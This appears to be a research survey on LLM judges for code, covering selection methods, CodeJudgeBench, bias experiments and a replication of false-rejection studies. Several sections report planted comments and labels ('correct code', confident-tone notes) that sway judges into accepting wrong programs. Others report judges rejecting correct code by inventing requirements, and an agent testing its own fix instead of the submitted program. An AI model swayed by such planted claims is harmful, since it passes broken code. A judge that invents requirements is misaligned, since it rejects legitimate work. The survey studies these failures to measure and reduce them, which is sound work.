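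The experiment has no majority vote for code because two correct programs rarely have the same text. The code-trained selector gained 3.4 points over a single attempt, out of a possible gain of 12.1. When stronger versions of Qwen3, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, wrote the programs, it gained only 0.7 points each time, while the prompted 8B model gained 4.1 and 2.5 points respectively. Accuracy during training was less steady for code than for mathematics and stopped improving sooner. Training on mathematics improved program selection about as much as training on code did.

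Toshniwal and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. Unit tests are less reliable than an answer checker, so the selector is sometimes rewarded for choosing a broken program or denied a reward for choosing a correct one. Judging a program also means considering unusual inputs, running time and implementation details, while a mathematics answer is simply right or wrong. A third reason may be that a model reading eight mathematics solutions can see which final answer would win a majority vote, whereas the outputs of programs aren't visible until someone runs them.

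### Why agreement overall can hide poor choices

As the SWE-RM results suggested, a scorer can do well on a test that pools many tasks just by recognising the easy ones. For example, a hypothetical judge that gives every program for the same task the same score could only tell easy tasks from hard ones.

| Task | Judge's score for every program | Correct programs | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
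| Easy | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| Hard | 0.2 | 1 | 9 |

Over all 20 programs, the correlation between score and correctness is 0.8 and the AUC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Within each task the AUC is 0.5, so choosing by score is no better than choosing at random.

To separate the two abilities, the score of candidate $i$ on task $x$ can be split into the task's average and the candidate's difference from it:

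$$S_{x,i} = \mu_x + \varepsilon_{x,i}$$

Every candidate for the same task shares $\mu_x$, so only $\varepsilon_{x,i}$ affects the choice.

Landesberg measured both parts on 5,000 chat prompts with four answers each. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, but choosing the answer with the highest GPT-5 score achieved only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random choice. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and four-fifths of the variation in the reference scores, was between prompts. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average score, the correlation fell to 0.27.

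Ties also made it harder to choose. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and two answers to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. On a sample of 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer reduced ties for first place from 99% of prompts to 29%. This took five times as many calls and raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%, a small gain given how many ties it removed. Rescoring only the top two answers, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with about twice the original number of calls.

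Obviously bad candidates also distort the measurement. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to the candidates for each prompt, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the serious answers. Programs that crash immediately could have the same effect on a test of code judges.

The gap is smaller when the labels record only whether an answer is correct. On 512 mathematics problems, where most of the variation was between solutions to the same problem, the correlation was 0.38 overall and 0.30 within problems. Iyengar found a similar pattern with R2E-Gym's reward model on SWE-bench Verified, where the AUC was 0.79 for patches pooled from all issues and 0.75 within an issue. An issue's average score correlated at 0.59 with the share of its patches that were correct, so the scores partly reflected how easy the issue was.

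Chance is 0.5, so on these patches about a seventh of the reward model's apparent advantage over chance came from differences between issues. This correction is modest, and it does not show how reliable the very highest scores are, which matters most for best-of-N.

### Choosing without a judge

*ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) uses no judge and instead chooses the candidate whose text is most typical of the pool. It measures the similarity of two texts as the number of words they share divided by the number of distinct words across both, and adds the same measure for sequences of two and three words. It then links the candidates in a network, with stronger links between more similar texts. It splits the network where the links are weakest, keeps the larger part, and repeats this until no clean split remains. Finally, it returns the candidate with the strongest total links to the rest of the remaining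 group.

Suppose this leaves three of the programs for the second-largest number, A, C and E. Their similarities, counting only single words and numbers, are as follows.

| | A: `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | C: `sorted(xs)[-2]` | E: `sorted(set(xs))[1]` | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | – | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.35 |
| C (wrong) | 0.75 | – | 0.40 | 1.15 |
| E (wrong) | 0.60 | 0.40 | – | 1.00 |

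The method returns A, the correct program, because A differs from each of the others in one place, while C and E differ from each other in two. This can work when mistakes are scattered, since each wrong program then differs from the common version in its own way. If most of the programs didn't remove duplicates, the method would return one like C. Choi and Li acknowledge that the method assumes the most common output is right.

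Given 16 programs per HumanEval problem from Qwen2.5-7B, ModeX solved 75.6% of the problems, compared with 69.9% for an average single attempt. A variant that drops atypical programs while the model is still writing them solved 78.7%. An LLM judge that read all 16 programs solved 65.2%, which is worse than choosing at random. The judge had to answer with only a number and no written analysis, so this result is weak evidence about judges that reason first. Choosing the program that the generating model gave the highest average probability solved 73.2%, and with CodeLlama this simpler method slightly outperformed ModeX.

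Some of the gain may be unrelated to program logic. In the same experiments, the larger Qwen2.5-14B and 32B models solved only about 30% of HumanEval problems in a single attempt, far less than the 7B model. Larger models should not be so much worse at simple Python, so many of their answers may have failed because of formatting. Picking a typical text would avoid some of those failures without detecting any bugs in the code.

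*Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit* (2026) also applies the idea to patches, with a selector that compares the lines each patch adds or deletes and returns the patch that overlaps most with the others. In Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison, choosing by similarity beat a random choice but not a judge that read the issue and the patches.

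## What sways a code judge: CodeJudgeBench and the bias tests

Variable names, comments, the order in which the programs appear and any note about where they came from can each affect a code judge's verdict, even though none of them changes what a program does. Measuring these effects takes a large set of programs already known to be right or wrong. Jiang and colleagues built one in CodeJudgeBench, a benchmark of 5,352 pairs.

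### Building the pairs

The pairs come from 1,055 contest problems in LiveCodeBench. Seven models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, wrote several answers to each problem. Jiang and colleagues checked the answers and randomly picked one right and one wrong answer for each pair. They dropped a problem if a model's answers were all right or all wrong.

| Task | What the judge reads | What decides the right answer | Pairs |
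|---|---|---|---|
| Code generation | The problem and two programs | The benchmark's tests | 2,103 |
| Code repair | The problem, a broken program, its error message and two repairs | The benchmark's tests | 2,409 |
| Test writing | The problem and two tests, each an input with an expected output | The known correct output | 840 |

General-purpose judges first write their own solution and then compare the two answers with it. Every judge compares each pair in both orders and must pick a winner, so guessing scores 50%. The table shows ten of the 26 judges.

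| Judge | Reasoning model | Generation | Repair | Test writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.0% | 84.9% | 79.5% | 82.1% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Yes | 79.2% | 83.3% | 77.3% | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.9% | 78.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 67.1% | 69.6% | 66.4% | 67.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 71.2% | 71.5% | 54.1% | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 58.3% | 65.9% | 53.2% | 59.1% |
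| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | No | 58.9% | 61.3% | 51.5% | 57.2% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 57.4% | 59.9% | 51.7% | 56.4% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B | No | 59.5% | 59.3% | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| AceCoder reward model, 32B | No | 57.8% | 51.5% | 56.6% | 55.3% |

Each of the 17 reasoning models had a higher average than any of the nine other models. A reasoning model writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, so it can trace a program on an example and correct mistakes in its own analysis. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, beat judges with 70 billion, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to this self-checking.

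Both 70-billion-parameter judges in that comparison are fine-tuned versions of the older Llama 3.1, so it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B make a better comparison. They are the same size and from the same family, but the first was trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek R1 and the second had extra training on code. The reasoning model's average is 10.5 points higher.

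Qwen3-8B's advantage almost disappears on test writing. When the judge compares two tests, it has no program to trace and has to work out the correct output for both inputs itself, which a small model often can't do on a contest problem.

Special training as a judge did not help the reasoning models. RM-R1-32B, which was trained from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B to write a rubric for each comparison, averaged 62.6%, about 5 points below the original model. The AceCoder reward model, which had improved best-of-N selection for three generating models, did little better than guessing. Its training pairs left out near misses, while the wrong answers in CodeJudgeBench come from strong models and often contain only a subtle error.

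### Order and grading

Swapping the order of the two answers changed some judges' accuracy by as much as 14 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B tended to prefer whichever answer came second. Qwen3-32B was more accurate when the correct answer came first in code generation and second in code repair. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most accurate judge, was also the least sensitive to order.

Averaging over both orders hides order bias, but the bias shows up when a judge has to make several comparisons in a row. Jiang and colleagues took five programs per problem and counted a success only if the judge preferred a correct program to every wrong one. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B are about equally accurate on single pairs from code generation (72.9% and 72.4%), but on the five-program test with programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, AceReason succeeded 29.9% of the time and Qwen3-14B 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues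 attribute the difference to AceReason's stronger order bias.

Grading each program separately avoids the order problem but produces many ties. The next table shows results for grading from 1 to 5 and for direct comparison, on code generation pairs from three of the models. The fourth column of figures is calculated as if a coin toss settled every tie.

| Judge | Right program graded higher | Wrong program graded higher | Tie | Accuracy with ties settled at random | Accuracy when comparing the pair |
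|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% | 74.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% | 74.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.7% | 9.7% | 51.6% | 64.5% | 71.0% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% | 65.3% |

Comparing the two programs directly is 5 to 11 points more accurate than grading each one separately. When the two grades differed, they were fairly reliable, with QwQ giving the correct program the higher grade 86% of the time, but those were probably the easier pairs.

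### Changing the surface of a program

In the version of CodeJudgeBench published at ACL 2026, Jiang and colleagues also renamed variables and added misleading comments, and found that every model was sensitive to such changes. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don’t Judge Code by Its Cover*, measured these effects in detail for eight judges. They used contest programs written by people in C++, Python, Java, JavaScript and Go. For each language there were 200 problems, each with one correct and one wrong program. After removing all comments, they made one of six changes that leave a program's behaviour the same:

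- a comment that reads "correct code"
- a comment that says an expert wrote the program
- a comment that says a beginner wrote it
- two or three comments that misdescribe what the program does
- random 24-letter names for all variables
- an extra function that the program never calls

Here are two of the changes, applied to programs for the second-largest distinct number.

```python
# correct code
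def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[-2]

# Return the second-smallest number
def second_largest(xs):
    return sorted(set(xs))[-2]
```

The first function adds a comment praising the code to candidate C, which is wrong when the largest number is repeated. The second adds a comment misdescribing the code to candidate A, which is correct. A judge that traced the code would ignore both comments.

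Moon and colleagues gave their judges one program at a time and had them reason step by step before giving a verdict. Each cell below shows the share of correct Python programs the judge accepted, followed by the share of wrong ones it accepted.

| Judge | No change | "Correct code" | Random names | Misleading comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% / 36.9% | 92.2% / 49.0% | 87.3% / 44.6% | 60.5% / 17.5% |
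| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% / 36.5% | 88.1% / 48.2% | 84.3% / 48.2% | 68.8% / 23.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% / 19.3% | 82.8% / 34.7% | 73.0% / 31.0% | 48.7% / 14.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% / 16.5% | 83.3% / 41.9% | 50.0% / 18.1% | 24.5% / 7.0% |

Two words of praise made every judge in the table more lenient, and Llama accepted wrong programs two and a half times as often. Misleading comments made all the judges stricter. One explanation is that models use the natural-language hints around code as a shortcut. *CodeCrash* (Lam, Wang and colleagues, 2025) asked 17 models to reason about what programs do and found that they often did this.

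The other changes had smaller effects. Across all judges and languages, misleading comments moved accuracy by 15.3 points on average, the beginner comment by 5.6, random names by 4.3 and the unused function by 3.1. Larger models were not always harder to mislead, since misleading comments moved GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points and that of the smaller GPT-4o-mini by 16.1.

In further tests on Python, random names of two or more letters made Gemini 2.0 Flash more lenient, even though such names make code harder for people to read. The effect grew with the length of the names, while single random letters made Gemini slightly stricter. Adding many unused functions also made it more lenient. With eight, it accepted 53% of wrong programs instead of 36.5%. Gemini may associate long names and extra code with sophistication.

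### Adding a label to one of two answers

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, changed the judge's instructions while keeping the programs the same. They used the CodeJudgeBench pairs and added a short note about each answer to make the two look different. One version describes the first answer as "a refined revision edited for clarity and correctness" and the second as "the original, unrefined draft". This note favours the broken program if candidate C comes first and A second, and the correct one if the order is reversed.

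The table shows the accuracy of three judges on code generation when the correct program is presented first or second. Zhao and colleagues do not say which version of GPT they used, and to save money they tested it only with the correct program first.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct first | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, correct second | Qwen3-4B, correct first | Qwen3-4B, correct second | GPT, correct first |
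|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 44.3% | 67.5% | 75.4% | 80.0% |
| Follows an expert handbook | 78.1% | 23.9% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 84.2% |
| Refined version | 86.9% | 16.8% | 76.7% | 65.5% | 89.2% |
| Confident tone | 92.6% | 8.4% | 76.4% | 66.9% | 88.9% |
| Long and detailed | 30.4% | 72.1% | 57.6% | 80.2% | 70.0% |
| Written by AlphaCode 2 | 66.1% | 38.7% | 70.0% | 75.7% | 82.5% |
| Written by the judge's own model family | 63.5% | 46.2% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 79.9% |

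When a note labels the first answer as confident in tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B chooses that answer 92% of the time. Its accuracy is therefore very high when the first answer is correct and very low when it is wrong. The judge follows the label because it has little other evidence to go on. It was close to guessing even without a note, so its accuracy averaged over the two positions falls only from 52.6% to 50.5%.

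Qwen3-4B judges better and moves less, by about 9 points in either direction for the same note. However, it gave a usable verdict on only 49% of the code generation pairs. On the rest, it often kept writing until it ran out of space or started solving the problem itself. The figures exclude these pairs, which may have been the hardest.

GPT's accuracy rose by about 9 points when the note favoured the correct program. A note favouring the wrong program would presumably have lowered it, but Zhao and colleagues did not measure this. The direction of the effect also depends on the task. In test writing, naming AlphaCode 2 as the source of the correct answer lowered GPT's accuracy from 77.5% to 62.5%.

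The note claiming that an answer was long counted against that answer. This does not necessarily contradict the well-known preference of LLM judges for long answers, because the note did not change the answer's length. When Moon and colleagues actually lengthened programs, Gemini became more lenient.

A label on an answer can sway a judge even when the judge explains its verdict in writing. On one problem, Qwen3-4B gave reasonable-sounding explanations for two opposite verdicts. The task was to make all the numbers in a list equal to the same palindrome with the smallest total change, and the correct program checked only the thousand palindromes nearest the median. Without a label, Qwen3-4B wrote that this shortcut might miss the best palindrome, and it chose the slower, wrong program. With a label saying that the first answer came with detailed reasoning, it described the same shortcut as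 efficient and chose the correct program.

Labels can also make a judge look more reliable than it is. When Zhao and colleagues ran each comparison twice without a note, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave the same verdict both times on 58.6% of the code generation pairs, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses. With the note about a confident tone, the figure rose to 86.1%. Repeating the comparison and taking a vote would only reinforce the label's effect.

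### Judging code from the same model family

A judge might also favour programs that resemble its own. To test this, Crupi, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization*, had eight models write Java and Python functions and then judge one another's work, along with functions written by people. The models were three sizes each of DeepSeek Coder and CodeLlama, plus GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. For each judge and each source of code, they calculated a bias coefficient:

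$$\text{bias} = \frac{\text{programs the judge accepts} - \text{programs that pass the tests}}{\text{all programs judged}}$$

If a judge accepts 60 of 100 programs and 40 of the 100 pass the tests, the coefficient is 0.2, so the judge overrates this source. A judge that accepts 20 wrong programs and rejects 20 correct ones gets a coefficient of zero because the two kinds of error cancel out, so a zero does not mean that the judge is accurate.

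On Java, GPT-4-turbo's coefficient was 0.41 for its own code, 0.35 for GPT-3.5-turbo's and between 0.19 and 0.30 for the other models'. This apparent self-preference was statistically significant, but the effect size was negligible. No other judge showed a significant preference for its own code. Among the models' programs, DeepSeek Coder 33B's coefficient was lowest for its own (0.24).

The coefficient also depends on how often the source is right, because a judge can overrate only wrong programs. This matters most for the human-written functions, which all pass the tests and so cannot have a coefficient above zero. GPT-4-turbo's coefficient for them was −0.47 because it rejected 47% of them. It rejected 28% of all correct Java functions, so it was harsher on correct code written by people than by models. Crupi and colleagues suggest that human code is less natural to a language model. Another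 possible reason is that the human functions cover every problem, while the models' correct functions come mainly from problems that models can solve, which may also be easier to judge.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether an answer's label affects judges, separately from its style. Telling a judge that an answer came from its own model family changed accuracy on code generation by less than 3 points. In test writing, it slightly lowered accuracy for all three judges when the labeled answer was correct, which is the opposite of self-preference.

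CodeJudgeBench can't test self-preference because both answers in a pair come from the same model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 90.5% of the pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 69.9% of its own. Other judges also did worse on Gemini's pairs, so the more likely explanation for the gap is that Gemini's mistakes are subtler.

### Which biases change the choice

A bias can change which candidate is chosen only if it affects some candidates' scores more than others. Suppose a judge would give A 0.7 and C 0.6, but only C has the comment "correct code", which adds 0.2 to its score. C then wins by 0.8 to 0.7.

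In Moon and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 70B accepted 49.0% of correct Python programs and 16.5% of wrong ones when neither had comments. It accepted 24.5% of correct programs with misleading comments and 41.9% of wrong programs marked "correct code". In a pool of programs altered in these two ways, a wrong program would be more likely to pass than a correct one.

Self-preference seldom matters in ordinary best-of-N, since one model writes all the candidates. It could matter when a system pools patches from several models, as in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, and one of those models is also the judge. Comments and variable names are a more common problem because they vary between samples. Order affects every pairwise comparison, since one program has to come first.

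A bias that affects all candidates equally can still do harm if the judge accepts or rejects programs one at a time, because it acts like a change in the acceptance threshold. If 20% of candidates are correct, GPT-4o's acceptance rates without comments imply that at most 36% of the programs it accepts are correct. Adding the comment "correct code" to every candidate lowers this limit to 32%. Adding misleading comments to every candidate raises it to 46%, but GPT-4o then rejects about 40% of the correct programs.

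These comments were planted, so the figures show how much a judge can be swayed, not how often ordinary comments mislead it. On CodeJudgeBench, where models wrote the comments as they normally would, the comments helped a little. Twelve judges averaged 71.4% accuracy when they read the full response, 70.3% with only the code and its comments, and 69.3% with only the code without comments.

### What the remedies achieve

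Judging each pair in both orders cancels a fixed preference for first or second place, but it does not make a weak judge better. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B scored 61.0% with the correct program first and 44.3% with it second, and its average of 52.6% is close to the 50% expected from guessing. Swapping also does not remove the bias caused by a comment or label that moves with the program. It can, however, reveal unreliable verdicts. Zhao and colleagues recommend that when the two orders produce different verdicts, the system should compile the programs, run tests or ask a person.

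Stripping comments lowers accuracy on ordinary programs by about one point in the CodeJudgeBench averages, but it removes the whole effect of planted comments. Moon and colleagues' original programs had no comments, so stripping the altered versions restores the original verdicts, and Llama's acceptance of wrong Python programs falls from 41.9% to 16.5%. Stripping is therefore worthwhile when candidates might contain claims about their own quality. The effect of variable names remains, but a system could rename the variables in all candidates by the same rule, which should make that bias more even across them.

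Asking the judge to write test cases before its verdict helped less. It reduced the average effect of the six changes on Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on wrong programs from 8.4 points to 4.1. But the judge's accuracy on unaltered programs fell from 71.6% to 66.8%, and the "correct code" comment still raised the share of wrong programs it accepted by 6.7 points.

Using several judges is unlikely to remove these biases, because most of the changes pushed different judges in the same direction. Random names made judges more lenient in 80% of the cases that Moon and colleagues tested, and misleading comments made them stricter in all but one case. Voting doesn't correct errors that most judges share, as the SPLIT experiments showed for wrong answers that most judges accept. A panel could reduce order bias more, since some judges lean toward the first answer and others toward the second.

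A stronger judge may be less easily swayed, but the evidence is mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most consistent when answers swapped positions, while comments misled GPT-4o more easily than its smaller version. The newest judges named in these studies date from 2025, and the worst collapse was in a model with 3 billion parameters, so the effects may differ considerably in size for the leading models of late 2026. A team can measure them on its own judge. The open-source library *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) automates such checks by testing whether an answer's score stays the same after edits that preserve its meaning and changes after edits that alter it.

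Testing a code judge requires both buggy and harmless edits. Crupi and colleagues planted small bugs in correct functions that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo had accepted, and each judge rejected at least 88% of the altered versions. But when the same functions were given harmless edits, such as turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, GPT-3.5-turbo still rejected about half of them, and GPT-4-turbo rejected 21% in Java and 36% in Python. Some of the judges' apparent skill at finding bugs was therefore a tendency to reject code on a second look.

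## Judges that reject correct code: an experiment and its replication

A false rejection usually does less harm than a false acceptance, but a judge that rejects most correct programs is of little use when there are only a few candidates. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models reject correct Python programs that they judge without running.

The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP and from QuixBugs, a set of 40 algorithms with known bugs. Each task had a program labelled correct and a buggy one, giving 737 pairs in the released data. Five models judged the programs one at a time, using three prompts. The first asked only whether the program met the requirement, yes or no. The second also asked for a short explanation. The third asked for a verdict and then, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

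The table shows the share of correct programs that each model rejected, averaged over the three benchmarks.

| Judge | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.4% | 59.2% | 73.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4% | 26.9% | 35.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.3% | 49.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 88.7% | 83.3% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 45.6% | 37.1% | 61.9% |
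| Average | 41.9% | 51.0% | 60.7% |

Every model rejected more correct programs when it also had to supply an explanation and a fix, whereas asking for an explanation alone had no consistent effect. Requiring both also reduced false acceptance, from 11.5% to 7.9% on average, but not by enough to make up for the extra rejections. On MBPP, GPT-4o went from accepting 19 buggy programs to almost none, while the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 to 451.

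With either prompt, the average true acceptance rate is about five times the average false acceptance rate. The precision ceiling in SPLIT's success formula depends on this ratio. The longer prompt therefore made the judges stricter without making their acceptances more reliable.

### Reasons for rejecting a correct program

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for these rejections by their main reason. The examples below are invented objections to candidate A, `sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which correctly returns the second-largest distinct number.

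| Reason | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that the algorithm is wrong, often without a counterexample | 48.2% | "The logic does not find the second-largest number" |
| Adds a requirement | 14.1% | "It must return `None` for an empty list" |
| Claims a boundary error | 13.2% | "`[-2]` is off by one" |
| Misreads the requirement | 11.7% | Takes "distinct" to mean numbers that occur only once |
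| Other | 12.8% | "Sorting is too slow" |

Complaints about speed or style were rare. Most explanations were that the program would give wrong results, which someone can check by running it. GPT-4o's verdict contradicted its explanation 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that the explanation described as correct.

### Running the proposed fix

A proposed fix gives the system something to test. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs both the submitted program and the fix on the benchmark's tests and on extra inputs written by GPT-4o. It then reconsiders the rejection:

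| Submitted program | Proposed fix | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes, with the same outputs on the extra inputs | Accepts the program, since the fix changed nothing |
| Passes | Fails | Accepts the program, since the fix broke it |
| Fails | Passes | Keeps the rejection |
| Fails | Fails | Falls back on the benchmark's tests and asks the judge again, up to twice |

The filter lowered average false rejection from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. False acceptance rose by at most 2.5 points for any model. However, a system that has the benchmark's tests could run them on every candidate, so these results don't show how much the filter would help a system without them.

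### The replication

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment in November 2026 with the same programs and prompts. The judges were GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Flash, MiMo V2.6 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. With the original scoring, they rejected 14.9% of the programs labelled correct when they gave only a verdict, and 20.3% when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. The older models had rejected 41.9% and 60.7%.

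Farrag then examined the labels. The released MBPP tests put their checks inside a function that nothing called, so every MBPP program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag called the function, every buggy program failed. This fault affected the filter but not the error rates in the first table, because Jin and Chen had labelled programs by their source rather than by running the tests.

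Other faults did affect the error rates. The 533 MBPP pairs contained only 91 distinct programs labelled correct, so one wrong label could count against a judge several times. Eight of those programs failed stronger tests, and they appeared in 46 pairs. More than half of the distinct buggy MBPP programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompts told judges to ignore. With the indentation repaired, 28 of them matched an apparently correct program, so a judge that followed the instructions and accepted one of these was marked wrong.

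Farrag removed programs whose labels disagreed with the strongest available tests, along with those the tests could not assess, and added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks. The resulting set had 424 programs labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. Further checks found inputs on which 79 of the 424 gave wrong results. One of the 79 was supposed to return the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7 it returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7.

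Many of the apparent false rejections were correct. In one round of checks, Farrag examined every program labelled correct that at least one judge had rejected under the longest prompt, and confirmed 39 new defects. In 29 of those cases, a judge's explanation had identified the defect.

### Newer models and better labels

After removing the 79 defective programs and restoring a few that the tests had wrongly excluded, Farrag recalculated the rates using what the paper calls adjudicated labels. The share of "correct" programs rejected falls at each step:

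| Judges and labels | Verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Original models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Newer models, labels checked against stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Newer models, adjudicated labels | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The first two rows use the same programs and scoring, so label errors cannot explain the difference between them. With the longest prompt, that difference makes up 40 of the 55 points between the first row and the last. Better models are the most likely reason, but Farrag also changed the temperature, the system prompt and the method of accessing the models. Results for two models from the same release also suggest that ability matters. With the longest prompt and the labels used in the third row, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%.

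The remaining drop of 14 points, from 20.3% to 5.9%, comes mainly from better labels, although the third row also includes the Java programs and uses a stricter method of reading the verdicts. This drop accounts for most of the newer models' apparent problem. The older models had a real problem as well. Even if a quarter of the original "correct" programs were defective and the older models had rejected all of those, they would still have rejected nearly half of the sound ones.

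The adjudicated rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly among programs that judges had rejected. The rates also depend on how strictly one reads the requirement. Twenty-nine of the removed programs fail only at numeric limits. If those programs count as correct, the false rejection rate is 5.0% when judges give only a verdict and 8.7% when they also give an explanation and a fix.

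The effect of the longer prompt persisted but was weaker. With adjudicated labels, the longer prompt raised false rejection by 2.2 percentage points and left false acceptance almost unchanged, at 0.8% compared with 1.0% when judges gave only a verdict. Despite the extra false alarms, it also gives developers fixes they can use. When judges correctly rejected a buggy program, 93.1% of their fixes passed the task's tests. But when they rejected a program with no known defect, 29% of the fixes broke it or would not run, so a search should not automatically replace a rejected candidate with the judge's version.

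The filter helped less than before. Using the labels from the third row, it reversed 62 of 195 false rejections of Python programs. It worked as well with only the examples in the requirement as with the hidden tests, which makes it more practical than the original experiment suggested. Many of the rejections it kept were probably right. In 82 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct original program gave different outputs on some generated input. The requirement supported the fix's output in 57 of those cases and the original program's in only 2.

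A judge that can run code may still test the wrong program. Farrag let OpenAI's Codex agent run Python while judging the HumanEval programs. The agent accepted no buggy programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones, compared with an average of 8.8% for the six judges without tools. In 168 of the 171 runs in which it used commands, the agent replaced the submitted program with its own fix and ran only the fix, which could not show whether the original program was broken.

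Label errors probably affect other studies of code judges too. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) resubmitted model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests to LeetCode, a website with its own tests for programming problems. LeetCode found errors in 20% of the programs for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones. CodeJudgeBench relies on LiveCodeBench's tests, so in some of its pairs both programs may be wrong.

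### Hardware code

Engineers describe digital circuits in languages such as Verilog, where correctness also depends on timing and on the number of bits in each signal. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) tested 12 models as judges on 114 pairs of Verilog modules, each with one correct and one buggy version. Most of the bugs were real mistakes by code-generating models, and simulation confirmed every label. The table shows results for six of the judges when they gave only a verdict followed by a short reason.

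| Judge | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.9% | 3.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 1.8% |

The 12 models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, and 11 of them accepted at most 3.5% of the buggy ones. As in Jin and Chen's experiment, judges often invented requirements, here about delays or how a circuit resets, for example. They also misapplied Verilog's rules or objected to legal syntax.

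Faulty labels distorted this benchmark in the opposite direction. Mahmud started with 120 pairs, but in six of them the "buggy" module had the right logic and failed only because of how the simulator handled timing. Those six pairs accounted for 59 of the 118 bugs that judges appeared to miss, so Mahmud excluded them from the main results.

The order of the verdict and the reasoning mattered a great deal. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict first, so a model was already committed to it when it wrote an explanation. Mahmud asked for the reasoning first and told the model to trace the circuit step by step. GPT-4.1's false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, and its overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 86.0%. The same tracing instruction did not help on average when the verdict still came first.

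GPT-4.1 also accepted more buggy modules, 8.8% of them, up from 1.8%. If one candidate in five is correct, its precision ceiling would fall from 85% to 70%. The more accurate judge would therefore be better for checking a single candidate but worse for a large search. The size of this difference is uncertain because the false-acceptance rates are based on only 10 and 2 accepted modules. The open-weight model Gemma 4 31B avoided the trade-off, reducing its false-rejection rate from 38.6% to 15.8% without accepting more buggy modules.

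### Planted bugs and natural ones

By the adjudicated rates, the judge is a very good scorer when it gives only a verdict, accepting 96.3% of correct programs and 1.0% of buggy ones. The success formula puts its precision ceiling at 96% when one candidate in five is correct, but at 49% when one in a hundred is, so even this judge would then be wrong about half the time it accepted a program. With an explanation and fix, the ceilings would be 97% and 54%, but that improvement comes from a difference in false acceptance that is too small to rely on.

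These ceilings may also be too optimistic. The false-acceptance rate was measured mostly on bugs planted in working programs, often by changing a single operator or value. A search has to reject the generating model's own mistakes, which can be part of a plausible but wrong solution.

Mahmud compared real and planted bugs on 42 hardware designs. For each design, 12 LLM judges saw one version with a real mistake by a code-generating model and another with a single planted change. They missed the real bug in 28 of 504 judgments (5.6%) and the planted one in 9 of 504 (1.8%). The real bugs were harder to catch for 10 of the 12 judges. The rate at which judges rejected correct code hardly differed, as expected, because both comparisons used the same correct modules.

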